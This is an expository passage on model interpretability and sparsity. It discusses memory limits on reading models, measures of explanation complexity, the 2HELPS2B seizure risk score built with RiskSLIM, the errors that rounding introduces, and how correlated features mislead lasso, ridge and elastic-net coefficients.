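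Miller was wary of the number seven. After listing the seven seas, the seven deadly sins and other sevens, he wrote that he suspected "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Nelson Cowan reviewed later evidence in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001). He described Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argued for a real limit of three to five. Psychologists still disagree about how to measure the limit. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, many now think the limit depends on how much attention a person has available to keep items active.

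Both Miller and Cowan count chunks, which are groups of items that a person treats as one. The letters F, B and I are one chunk to someone who has heard of the FBI and three to someone who hasn't. The number of chunks in a model therefore depends on the reader as well as on the formula. A loan officer may group missed payments and existing debt as "trouble with credit", while an applicant sees them as separate.

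The larger problem is that these limits concern how much people can remember once the items are out of sight, and a printed model stays on the page. A loan officer who scores an applicant with the bank's formula works through one coefficient at a time and has to remember only the running total. Thirty coefficients would take her much longer, but she would not have to remember them all at once.

Memory limits matter more when someone has to use a model without looking at it, as a doctor might with a score at the bedside. They also matter when a reader thinks about several coefficients together, for example to work out how an applicant could make up for two missed payments. Here a limit of about four items seems a better guide than seven, but neither number comes from experiments on models.

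The apartment experiments suggest that people can struggle with a list of coefficients even when its length is within Miller's limit of seven plus or minus two. People who saw eight coefficients simulated the model worse than any other group, even though the coefficients stayed on the screen. The 2021 version of the paper attributes the distraction to visual overload, which affects what people notice on a display, and distinguishes this from the load on working memory. A designer could reduce visual overload by hiding the coefficients until the user asks for them, without removing any from the model.

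### Lines, terms and new concepts

An explanation can be complex in several ways, and a single count does not distinguish them. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), by Narayanan and colleagues, gave people an input, an output and a rule-based explanation, and asked whether the output was consistent with the input and the explanation. The experiments varied the size of the explanation, the number of new concepts it introduced and how often terms recurred. Increasing any of these made people slower and less satisfied with the explanation.

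*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), by Lage and colleagues, describes the variations in more detail. The explanations were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Their size depended on the number of lines and the number of terms in each line's output. A new concept could be explicit, meaning that the explanation named it and reused the name, or implicit, meaning that the same combination of conditions recurred without a name. In the 2021 version of their paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues summarise this work as showing that both the number of concepts and the size of the model affect how well people can simulate it.

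Naming a concept can shorten a set of rules, but it gives the reader one more idea to learn. Suppose three of a bank's rules begin "if the applicant has missed a payment and has debts above 40% of income". The bank could define this condition once as "overstretched" and use that word in all three rules. A measure based on length alone would always rate the version with the new name as simpler.

The same difficulty arises with coefficients. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which proposed chunks as the basic units of an explanation, gives the example of a feature called "neurological disorder" that stands for a collection of diseases. A model that uses this feature has one nonzero coefficient for it, while a model that lists the diseases separately might have twenty. A neurologist would probably find the shorter model easier to understand, but a patient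 might need the list to tell whether the feature applies to her.

### Counting the operations

Another way to measure a model's complexity is to count the operations, such as additions and comparisons, needed to run it by hand. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack and colleagues tested this measure with decision trees, neural networks and logistic regressions, which turn a linear sum into a probability. They asked people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific to work out a model's output for a given input, and to work out what would happen if the input changed. People took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations increased. They did better with trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks, at least for the small models and the layouts in the study.

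For ordinary linear models, counting operations would rank models in the same order as counting nonzero coefficients, because each nonzero coefficient requires one multiplication and one addition or subtraction. The two-feature apartment model takes four operations, and the eight-feature model takes sixteen.

A model's size and the number of operations needed to run it diverge when models have different forms. A balanced binary decision tree with 64 leaves looks large, but a person following it for one apartment makes only six comparisons. A small neural network with ten inputs and ten units in its first layer needs up to 100 multiplications in that layer alone. Operation counts therefore make it possible to compare a tree with a linear model. But they measure only how easy a model is to run on one case, and a person who has followed six comparisons through the tree knows very little about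 the other 63 leaves.

An operation count also treats every step as equally hard. Multiplying a subway distance of 0.173 miles by a large coefficient counts as one operation, the same as multiplying one bathroom by $350,000. Clinical scores make the arithmetic easier by using small whole numbers.

### When people prefer the longer model

A reader might want more from a model than the ability to run it. Fürnkranz and colleagues studied plausibility, or how convincing a rule seems, and found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules. A rule with more conditions may sound more convincing because it gives more reasons. It also applies to fewer cases and takes longer to check, so the same reader might find it more convincing but harder to use.

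Bertsimas and colleagues note that practitioners sometimes prefer deeper decision trees because they can explain and justify them more convincingly. A doctor who normally asks six questions before deciding on treatment may distrust a tree that uses only two. An analyst who shortens the tree to please her may therefore displease her instead. Her preference does not show, however, that she could predict the deeper tree's output more accurately.

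The apartment experiments found a similar gap between what people feel and what they can do. In the first experiment, people were more confident in the short, visible model than in the long, hidden one and could simulate it better, but they followed its advice no more closely. People's preference for a model is therefore weak evidence that they understand it, whether they prefer the shorter model or the longer one.

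How long an explanation people will accept also depends on why they are reading it. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a short list of changes that would work, with a scientist studying a model of how proteins interact. The scientist may be willing to spend much longer on the explanation and rule out false leads, because missing a real one would be worse.

### Scoring the steps of an explanation

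Bertsimas and colleagues propose a measure that takes account of how an explanation unfolds. Their earlier example, in which the order of two steps mattered greatly although the count was two either way, shows why they wanted one. They score an explanation by the errors of all the models that the reader meets on the way to the final one:

score = Σ_k γ^k c_k,

where c_k is the mean squared error after step k and γ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. A lower score is better. A large γ makes late steps expensive, so short explanations win. A small γ puts most of the weight on the first step, so the reader should start with a model that is already fairly accurate.

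Their model of a child's age, 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, can be reached in more than two steps. The explainer could start with a smaller coefficient for height, add weight and then correct the first coefficient. The scores for three explanations of this same model are:

| Steps | Error after each step | Score with γ = 1 | Score with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height at 2.12, then weight | 1.13, 0.25 | 1.38 | 3.26 |
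| Weight, then height at 2.12 | 4.74, 0.25 | 4.99 | 10.48 |
| Height at 1.70, then weight, then height corrected to 2.12 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 | 1.28 | 4.92 |

With γ = 1, the three-step explanation is slightly better than the best two-step one. Its first model is much more accurate because its height coefficient of 1.70 compensates for the absence of weight, which is strongly correlated with height. With γ = 2, the extra step outweighs this advantage and the two-step explanation is better. The ranking changes at a γ of about 1.14.

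As γ grows without limit, this measure ranks models by their number of nonzero coefficients and uses error only to break ties. As γ approaches zero, it gives the best scores to models that the explainer can build greedily, by choosing at each step the single change that reduces the error most. In the example, the first greedy step gives the reader a good model, with an error of 0.42, but the second reduces the error only to 0.39, compared with 0.25 for the full model.

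The measure can then show how much accuracy an analyst must give up to get a better interpretability score. But Bertsimas and colleagues assume that removing the last step of an explanation never makes it less interpretable to readers, which conflicts with their own remark about practitioners who prefer deeper trees. They also leave the user to choose γ. For the child's age, an analyst who sets γ to 1 would recommend the three-step explanation and one who sets it to 2 would recommend the two-step explanation, and only a test on readers could show which is easier to follow.

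## Building a seizure risk score from a few features

Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so hospital staff can detect them only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* cites a meta-analysis of more than 20,000 critically ill adults, in which continuous EEG found nonconvulsive seizures in 17.9%. But continuous monitoring takes a lot of work and money. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* warns that when resources are limited, monitoring some patients for a long time may leave others without monitoring.

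2HELPS2B, which Aaron Struck and colleagues published in 2017, helps staff decide whom to monitor. They add it up from five EEG findings and the patient's history. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, which they revised after the score came out, give the items and points:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Any of the standard EEG patterns at a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
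| Periodic discharges on one side or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 |
| Fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| Previous seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges (fast bursts of less than ten seconds) | 2 |

The total converts to a risk of seizure in the next 24 hours:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
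| Risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

These risks follow the formula 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose a woman had a seizure last year, and her EEG shows isolated spikes and, over the left side of the brain, periodic discharges once a second. She gets one point for the past seizure and one for each EEG finding, so her score is 3 and her seizure risk is 50%. A brief rhythmic discharge would add two points, raising her score to 5 and her risk to 88%. The usual advice is to monitor patients for at least one hour if they score 0, 12 hours if they score 1, and 24 hours if they score 2 or more, so she would get at least 24 hours with or without the brief rhythmic discharge.

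The data came from 5,427 EEG recordings at 41 hospitals, with 87 features for each. Seizures followed in 12.5% of cases. In fivefold cross-validation, the score had an AUC of 0.819. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who later has a seizure scores higher than one who does not, and guessing would give 0.5. The calibration error, which is the average difference between the predicted risks and the observed seizure rates, was 2.7 percentage points.

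Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* that several later studies validated the score on continuous EEG. They tested it on 670 routine recordings from a hospital in Taiwan, most only 20 to 30 minutes long. They excluded 26 recordings that already showed a seizure. Of the rest, 86 were followed by a seizure within 24 hours, and all 86 had a score of at least 1. The seizure rate at a score of 1 was 12%, as predicted, and all five patients with a score of 4 or more had a seizure. However, brief rhythmic discharges appeared in only three of the 670 recordings, so the study hardly tested the one item worth two points. The researchers also looked for convulsive seizures, while the score is most useful for seizures that staff cannot see.

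### How RiskSLIM chose the points

Doctors have often written such scores by hand. A panel of experts chose the five items and the points of CHADS₂, a well-known score for the risk of stroke. Ustun and Rudin instead let an algorithm choose the items and points together. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

(1/n) Σ_i ln(1 + exp(−y_i s_i)) + C₀||w||_0,

where w holds the points for each feature and s_i is patient i's total, including a constant that the count leaves out. The outcome y_i is 1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not. Every entry of w must be a small whole number, for example between −5 and 5.

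The first term is the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A patient with a predicted risk of 88% adds 0.13 to the sum if she has a seizure and 2.13 if she doesn't. A prediction of 50% adds 0.69 either way.

The logistic loss is convex, but counting nonzero coefficients and requiring coefficients to be whole numbers make the full problem NP-hard. RiskSLIM replaces the loss with a set of planes that touch it from below, which take much less computation. It then runs a branch-and-bound search and adds a new plane whenever the search reaches a whole-number solution. Because the planes never rise above the loss, they also give the lower bound that the algorithm needs to prove a score optimal.

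For a later four-item version of the seizure score, this took at most 20 minutes, but it can take longer. After 20 minutes on a data set of 4,601 emails with 57 features, RiskSLIM had found a good spam score, but the gap between its objective and the lower bound was still 27.8%.

### Why rounding can spoil a score

A more common way to get whole numbers is to fit a lasso or a similar penalised regression and round its coefficients. Ustun and Rudin give one such model for the seizure data:

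−2.35 + 0.91 × (periodic or rhythmic pattern) + 0.03 × (previous seizures) + 0.61 × (frequency of one-sided periodic discharges in Hz).

Rounding each number gives −2, 1, 0 and 1, so previous seizures disappear from the model. To avoid losing small coefficients, analysts often multiply everything first so that the largest coefficient becomes 5. Here that means multiplying by about 5.5, which gives −13, 5, 0 and 3 after rounding. The three versions assign very different risks to the same patients:

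| Patient | Original | Rounded | Multiplied, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern and no previous seizures | 9% | 12% | 0.0002% |
| Previous seizures, discharges at 1 Hz | 31% | 50% | 0.7% |
| Previous seizures, discharges at 2 Hz | 45% | 73% | 12% |

Rounding changes each coefficient separately, regardless of the effect on the loss. Here it moved the constant and two of the coefficients upwards, so the errors added up. Multiplying first makes the rounding finer, but it also stretches the differences between patients by a factor of 5.5. An analyst can correct most of this distortion by dividing the total by 5.5 before converting it to a risk, which gives 9%, 29% and 41%. The score still leaves out previous seizures, and no adjustment to the total can make up for that.

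The same thing happened on a larger scale when Ustun and Rudin used data on 41,188 telemarketing calls to predict who would open a bank account. Rounding set every coefficient to zero, and the model gave all customers a risk of 11.9%. Since 11.3% of them opened an account, the model looked very well calibrated, although it did not distinguish between customers at all.

With at most five features per model, RiskSLIM had the best AUC on five of six data sets and the best calibration on five. The exception on AUC was a mammogram data set, where multiplying and rounding did slightly better (0.846 against 0.843). Rounding therefore does not always reduce accuracy, but it provides no lower bound to show how much a better choice of whole numbers might improve the model.

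FasterRisk, which Jiachang Liu, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published in 2022, is much faster than RiskSLIM and makes rounding less likely to harm a model's fit. It first finds a good sparse model with ordinary decimal coefficients, then swaps features to collect other models that fit almost as well. It tries several multipliers on each model's coefficients, rounds the results to integers in a way that limits the increase in loss, and divides the total score by the multiplier when computing the risk. It gives users several scores to choose from but doesn't prove that any of them is optimal.

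### A price or a limit

The constant C₀ is the penalty for each feature the model uses. If C₀ is 0.001, RiskSLIM keeps a feature only if dropping it would raise the average loss by at least 0.001. With 5,427 recordings, that is a drop of about 5.4 in the total log-likelihood.

The penalty for each feature is easier to picture in SLIM, the earlier method by Ustun and colleagues for yes-or-no predictions, because its loss is the share of cases the model gets wrong. They set C₀ to 0.006 for a breast cancer score fitted to about 546 biopsies, so each feature had to correct at least four mistakes to be included.

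AIC and BIC also penalize each nonzero coefficient. Dividing either criterion by 2n gives the RiskSLIM objective, with C₀ = 1/n for AIC and C₀ = ln n/(2n) for BIC. For the seizure data, these penalties are about 0.00018 and 0.00079. They depend only on the number of recordings, not on whether a doctor or a computer adds up the score, which helps explain why Ustun and colleagues consider both criteria poor guides to interpretability.

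An analyst can also set a hard limit on the number of features and make C₀ tiny, such as 10⁻⁸. Each feature up to the limit then adds almost no penalty, but the model can't include any more, however much they would improve the fit. The seizure score got its six items this way.

Limiting the number of features can also produce models that no value of the penalty C₀ would. Suppose the best models with one, two and three features have losses of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.30. The second feature lowers the loss by only 0.01, so two features beat one only if C₀ is below 0.01. But the third feature lowers the loss by another 0.09, so with a penalty that small, three features beat two. A limit of two gives the two-feature model directly. This matters when something other than the data determines the number of features, such as how many a doctor can remember.

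### What else made the score usable

Ustun and colleagues warn that sparsity is only one aspect of interpretability. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* adds that a model can be too sparse, because people may think it oversimplifies a complicated problem. Much of 2HELPS2B's usefulness comes from choices that the number of nonzero coefficients does not measure.

Because the points are whole numbers, staff can add up the score in their heads. They can also turn a score with few items into a simple rule. In the four-item version, a patient scores 2 or more exactly when the EEG shows at least one of three patterns, so a doctor who acts at that threshold can check for those patterns instead of adding up points.

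The signs of the points agree with what doctors expect. When features are correlated, a regression can give a known risk factor a negative coefficient, just as the apartment model gave one to the number of rooms. Ustun and Rudin added constraints to prevent this, so that previous seizures, for example, could not lower the risk. Ustun and colleagues illustrate the problem with the statement that rhinoceroses can fly, which is easy to understand but nobody would believe.

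The items were also familiar. Hsiao and colleagues note that the score follows the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's standard terminology, which neurologists already use to describe these recordings. A score built from six equally predictive measurements that only an engineer could name would have had the same number of nonzero coefficients.

Familiar items can still take a long time to check. The first item in 2HELPS2B asks about the frequency of any pattern, so a doctor may have to look for several patterns before awarding a single point. Struck and his colleagues later asked for a version with at most four items that would be quicker to use. A fifth item would have raised the AUC from 0.801 to 0.816, but it was the frequency of any pattern again, and they decided that the gain did not justify the extra time. Ustun and Rudin suggest replacing the plain count with a penalty that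 charges more for features that are harder to check:

Σ_j c_j 1[w_j ≠ 0],

where c_j is the cost of checking feature j. The L0 count is the special case in which every feature costs the same.

### What a short model gives up

The seizure data allow a fairly direct estimate of how much accuracy the limits cost. These are the cross-validated results for linear models of different sizes:

| Model | Features | AUC | Calibration error |
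|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression, no limit | 29 | 0.844 | 2.6% |
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | 0.819 | 2.7% |
| RiskSLIM, at most five features | 5 | 0.816 | 3.4% |
| RiskSLIM, at most four features | 4 | 0.801 | 2.5% |
| Penalised logistic regression, at most four features | 4 | 0.742 | 4.4% |

Going from 29 features to six lowered the AUC by 0.025. Out of 100 pairs of patients, each with one patient who had a later seizure and one who didn't, the six-feature score would put two or three fewer in the right order. Its calibration was practically as good. The differences between four, five and six features are small compared with the variation across the five test sets, where the AUC of the four-feature score ranged from 0.758 to 0.841.

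RiskSLIM reached an AUC of 0.801 with four features, even though it could use only whole numbers and had to obey the doctors' other constraints. A team that knew only the two logistic regressions would conclude that a limit of four features lowers AUC by 0.10, but more than half of that drop came from the way the regression chose and shrank its coefficients. All five models are linear, so the table does not show how much a more flexible model might have gained.

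Other comparisons have found no loss of accuracy with shorter models. The SLIM score for breast cancer adds three measurements from a biopsy, each from 1 to 10, and predicts cancer if the total exceeds 10. Its error on new cases was 2.2%, against 3.7% for a lasso model with six measurements. The test set had only about 137 cases, so the difference is three mistakes against five. This is too small to show that the shorter model was better, but it is reasonable evidence that it was not much worse.

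There is also a theoretical reason why a short model might do well on new cases. Ustun and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a finite set satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(|L| + 1) − ln δ)/(2N)],

where |L| is the number of coefficient vectors that the analyst allows and N is the number of training cases. Unlike AIC, this formula takes account of the search, because it covers every model that the search could have picked. For the seizure data, with 87 features and points from −5 to 5, the margin at 95% confidence is about 14 percentage points. A limit of six features reduces it to about 6. That is still a weak guarantee, since a model that never predicts a seizure would be wrong only 12.5% of the time.

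More recent work has moved towards additive models, which give each feature a curve instead of a single coefficient and add up the results. A curve can show that risk rises with age only after 60. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. For predicting a quantity, the most accurate were generally explainable boosting machines, which are additive models, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. This suggests that straight-line models often lose accuracy because of the straight lines, not the number of features. For predicting one of two classes, as with seizures, no method was consistently the most accurate. Methods that directly optimised for sparsity took much longer to train.

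The benchmark did not include random forests or large neural networks, so it cannot show how far readable models as a group fall behind the most accurate ones. It cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, who found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their study concentrated on additive models, which can use many features, so it is better evidence for readable curves than for scores with five or six items. The safest way to estimate how much accuracy a short score loses is to fit a larger model to the same data, as Ustun and Rudin did for seizures.

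## What happens to two correlated features

Correlated features led Ustun and Rudin to constrain the signs in the seizure score, but correlation can make zeros misleading too. A constructed example shows this without any sampling noise. Suppose that across a whole population

y = x₁ + x₂,

where both features are standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The two features matter equally. The variance of y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.9, and a model with both features predicts y perfectly.

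If only one coefficient can be nonzero and it goes to x₁, its best value is the covariance of x₁ with y, which is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. The model explains 1.95² = 3.8025 of the variance and leaves 0.0975, or 2.5%, unexplained. By symmetry, x₂ alone would do equally well.

The coefficient of 1.95 combines the effect of x₁, which is 1, with the 0.95 of x₂'s effect that x₁ can stand in for. The unexplained 0.0975 is 1 − 0.95², the variance of the part of x₂ that x₁ cannot predict. For any correlation r, the coefficient is 1 + r and the unexplained share is (1 − r)/2:

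| Correlation | Coefficient of x₁ alone | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 1.95 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.5% |

The effect of x₂ on y is 1 in every row, but leaving x₂ out increases the mean squared error by less as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.95, best subset selection drops one of the features once the penalty for a nonzero coefficient exceeds a mean squared error of 0.0975.

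Ridge regression and the lasso both keep the two features. If they minimise half the mean squared error plus their usual penalties, ridge gives each feature a coefficient of 1.95/(1.95 + λ) and the lasso gives each 1 − λ/1.95. With λ = 0.195, these are 0.91 and 0.90. In samples, noise breaks the tie between the features, which is why the lasso is known for keeping one feature from a correlated group and dropping the rest, as Zou and Hastie (2005) describe in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. If noise in y moved the features' covariances with y from 1.95 each to 2.00 and 1.90, even least squares would give coefficients of 2 and 0.

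### Exact duplicates

When the correlation is 1, x₁ and x₂ are the same numbers and y = 2x₁. Any two coefficients that add up to 2 then predict y perfectly, and only the penalty distinguishes them:

| Coefficients | L0 count | Lasso penalty (sum of absolute values) | Ridge penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

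The L0 count is lowest when one feature, no matter which, has all the weight. The ridge penalty is lowest when they share it equally. The lasso penalty is the same for every split without a negative coefficient, so it gives no reason to choose among them. (In practice the lasso and ridge penalties also pull the total somewhat below 2.)

Zou and Hastie prove that any strictly convex penalty gives identical features identical coefficients. If the coefficients differed, replacing both with their average would leave every prediction unchanged and reduce the penalty, so the original pair could not have been the minimum. The lasso penalty is convex but not strictly convex, and averaging two positive coefficients leaves it unchanged.

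The lasso solution an analyst sees can depend on the software. Ryan Tibshirani's *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) gives an example with five observations and ten features. At the same penalty, one algorithm returned nonzero coefficients of −0.893, 0.620, 0.375 and 0.497, and another returned −0.893, 0.869, 0.624 and 0. The two solutions make the same predictions and have the same sum of absolute values, but the first has four nonzero coefficients and the second has three.

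Tibshirani also shows that two such solutions never give the same feature coefficients of opposite signs, and that the solution is unique with probability one if the features come from a continuous distribution. Multiple solutions are mainly a problem with discrete features, such as two yes/no questions where each loan applicant gave the same answer to both. He gives a method for computing the lowest and highest value of each coefficient across all the solutions. An analyst can report these ranges to show which coefficients are nonzero in every solution and which could have been zero.

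### What a reader wrongly concludes from a zero

In the one-feature model of y, the zero coefficient on x₂ means that adding x₂ to a model that already has x₁ would improve the predictions only slightly. A reader can easily take it to mean that x₂ has no effect on y.

The difference matters when someone wants to change y. Suppose the equation y = x₁ + x₂ is causal. Raising either feature by one standard deviation while holding the other fixed would raise y by 1, but the model predicts an increase of 1.95 for x₁ and none for x₂. A reader who relied on the model would ignore x₂ and expect almost twice the actual effect from changing x₁.

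The one-feature model's accuracy also depends on the features staying correlated. If their correlation fell to 0.5 in a new population, the model 1.95 × x₁ would leave 32% of the variance unexplained instead of 2.5%, while the model with both features would still predict perfectly.

A zero can be especially misleading when the dropped feature is a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, and the kept feature is a proxy for it. Suppose x₂ records whether an applicant belongs to an ethnic group and x₁ describes her neighbourhood. A bank that uses 1.95 × x₁ can truthfully say that ethnicity has a coefficient of zero in its formula, and two applicants with the same x₁ will get the same score. But when x₂ is one standard deviation higher, x₁ is 0.95 higher on average, so the average score rises by 1.95 × 0.95, or about 1.85. With both features in the model, it would rise by 0.95 + 1 = 1.95. Setting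 the coefficient for ethnicity to zero therefore reduces the gap between the groups by only 5%.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes indirect bias, which works through proxies, from bias through the protected attribute itself. To find indirect bias, an auditor has to compare the groups' scores, which requires data on ethnicity even though the model does not use it. The L0 count does not help, because it equals one whether the bank keeps neighbourhood or ethnicity.

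### Keeping a feature that does not matter

Correlation can also cause the opposite error, a nonzero coefficient for a feature that has no effect. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, work out when the lasso produces this error even with unlimited data.

Their example has two uncorrelated features, x₁ and x₂, and a third that is partly a mixture of them:

x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e,

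where e is independent noise and everything has a variance of 1. The outcome depends only on x₁ and x₂, plus noise. In one version the true coefficients are 2 and 3, and in the other they are −2 and 3. A correct model would give x₃ a coefficient of zero in both.

The lasso can leave a feature at zero only if the feature's covariance with the residual, the part of y that the model has not yet explained, is no larger than λ in absolute value. Take true coefficients of 2 and 3, and suppose the lasso had correctly left out x₃. It would shrink the other two coefficients to 2 − λ and 3 − λ, which leaves a residual of λx₁ + λx₂ plus noise. The covariance of x₃ with this residual is

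(2/3)λ + (2/3)λ = (4/3)λ,

which is larger than λ. So the lasso cannot leave out x₃, however small the penalty. If the true coefficients are −2 and 3, the residual is −λx₁ + λx₂, the two terms cancel, and the covariance is zero. The lasso then leaves x₃ out.

Solving the problem for the whole population gives these coefficients for x₁, x₂ and x₃:

| λ | True coefficients 2, 3 and 0 | True coefficients −2, 3 and 0 |
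|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7, 2.7, 0.3 | −1.9, 2.9, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0.8, 1.8 | −1, 2, 0 |
| 2.5 | 0, 0, 0.83 | 0, 0.5, 0 |

When the true coefficients are 2 and 3, the lasso model with two nonzero coefficients includes the irrelevant x₃ and gives the relevant x₁ a coefficient of zero. This happens because a coefficient of 1 on x₃ can replace 2/3 on each of x₁ and x₂, which adds 1 to the sum of absolute coefficients and removes 4/3.

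Best subset selection would find the right pair if allowed two features. If allowed only one, it would also select x₃, which leaves about 15% of the explainable variance unexplained, compared with 31% for x₂. So a strict limit on the count can lead to an irrelevant feature being selected even without the lasso's shrinkage.

Zhao and Yu call the general rule the irrepresentable condition. Regress each irrelevant feature on the relevant ones, multiply each resulting coefficient by the sign of that relevant feature's true coefficient, and add up the results. The total must be below 1 in absolute value:

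|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1,

where C₁₁ holds the correlations among the relevant features, C₂₁ holds those between irrelevant and relevant features, and β₁ holds the true nonzero coefficients. In the example the total is 4/3 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. Apart from a technicality about totals that approach 1, the lasso finds the right features as the data grow if the condition holds, and cannot be relied on to do so if it fails.

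An analyst cannot check the irrepresentable condition directly, because it depends on which features are relevant and on the signs of their effects. She can instead check a stricter condition, that every correlation is safely below 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant features. If this is met, the irrepresentable condition holds whatever the signs. But the limit is 0.2 for three relevant features and about 0.05 for ten, which few real data sets would meet.

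To see how often the condition holds, Zhao and Yu generated random correlation matrices. With 32 features, it held in 83% of the matrices when four features were relevant, 22% when eight were, and 1.3% when sixteen were. Real correlations are not random in this way, so these percentages are only a rough guide. They suggest that the lasso's zeros are more trustworthy when very few features matter, but the analyst usually has to assume that this is the case.

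The error comes from shrinkage. The lasso makes the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ too small, and x₃ makes up part of the shortfall. One remedy that worked in simulations is to use the lasso to choose a first set of features and then run best subset selection on that set. Applying BIC to every subset also finds the right features with enough data.

### Keeping correlated features together

Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net for cases in which analysts would rather keep a whole group of correlated features than an arbitrary member of it. It minimises

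Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² + λ₁ Σ_j |β_j| + λ₂ Σ_j β_j²,

so it adds a ridge penalty to the lasso. The ridge part makes the whole penalty strictly convex, so exact duplicates get equal coefficients.

For features that are merely similar, Zou and Hastie prove a bound. If each feature has a sum of squares of one and the coefficients of features i and j have the same sign, their proof gives

|β_i − β_j| ≤ (‖y‖/λ₂) √(2(1 − ρ)),

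where ρ is the correlation between the two features and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared outcomes. At the minimum, the fit pulls each coefficient away from zero exactly as hard as the penalties pull it back. Subtracting this balance for feature j from the one for feature i cancels the lasso terms and leaves

λ₂(β_i − β_j) = (x_i − x_j)ᵀ × residual.

The right-hand side is at most the length of x_i − x_j times the length of the residual. The first length is √(2(1 − ρ)), and the second is at most ‖y‖. *On grouping effect of elastic net* (Zhou, 2013) shows that the same bound holds when the coefficients have different signs.

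When ‖y‖ and λ₂ are both 1, the coefficients can differ by at most 0.32 at a correlation of 0.95 and by at most 0.14 at 0.99. The bound is fairly weak at 0.95, because no feature could get a coefficient above 0.5 on its own with that much ridge penalty. It becomes useful for near duplicates. The plain lasso (λ₂ = 0) has no such bound.

In the first version of the elastic net, the two penalties shrank the coefficients twice, which hurt predictions. Zou and Hastie therefore multiply the final coefficients by 1 + λ₂. They show that the result is equivalent to a lasso that divides every correlation between features by 1 + λ₂. With λ₂ = 1, a correlation of 0.95 becomes 0.475.

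The price is usually a higher count. These are the median numbers of nonzero coefficients in their four simulations:

| Simulation | Features that matter | Lasso | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 of 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 20 of 40 | 24 | 27 |
| 4 | 15 of 40 | 11 | 16 |

The elastic net predicted better than the lasso in all four simulations, with errors 13% to 27% lower. The largest improvement came in the fourth, where the 15 relevant features formed three groups of five near copies. The lasso left out some of the copies, while the elastic net kept about the right number of features. In the first and third simulations, the lasso already kept too many features and the elastic net kept even more. The elastic net's models are more complex by the L0 count in all four simulations, but a reader who knew about the three groups in the fourth might find the elastic net's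 16 coefficients no harder to follow than the lasso's 11.

The elastic net does not have to raise the count. On the prostate data, Zou and Hastie found that the lasso and the elastic net each kept five features, but the elastic net chose capsular penetration where the lasso chose benign enlargement. On the 30 test men, the elastic net's error was 0.381 and the lasso's was 0.499, a difference smaller than the lasso's standard error of 0.161. Cross-validation had set λ₂ to 1,000, so the elastic net was evaluating each feature separately, with practically no adjustment for correlations.

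When the analyst knows the groups in advance, she can use the group lasso instead. Its penalty is

λ Σ_g √p_g ‖w_g‖,

where p_g is the number of features in group g and ‖w_g‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. This penalty sets all the coefficients in a group to zero together or lets all of them be nonzero. A bank could put income and savings in a group called "means", so that neither could drop out while the other stayed. It would then make more sense to count groups than coefficients. But the bank has to define the groups, and a group with one useful feature and nine useless ones brings in all ten.

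### When every coefficient is nonzero

Keeping all the correlated features avoids misleading zeros but can make the nonzero coefficients misleading. Sharma, Liu and colleagues study this problem in two physics data sets in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026).

One data set describes 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The aim is to predict that temperature from 81 features, mostly summaries of eight properties of the chemical elements in each material, such as the mean and the geometric mean of their atomic masses. The other describes 40,000 particles in a simulated liquid that can form a glass. The aim is to predict how far each particle moves, using six properties of its surroundings, each averaged over ten distances to give 60 features. Many of the features in both sets are near duplicates.

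The researchers set two requirements for reading a coefficient as a physical contribution. The coefficient should stay about the same when the model is fitted to new data from the same source, and physically similar features should have similar coefficients. With ten observations per feature, least squares failed the first requirement in both data sets, because the coefficients varied across 500 resamples by about as much as their average size, or more.

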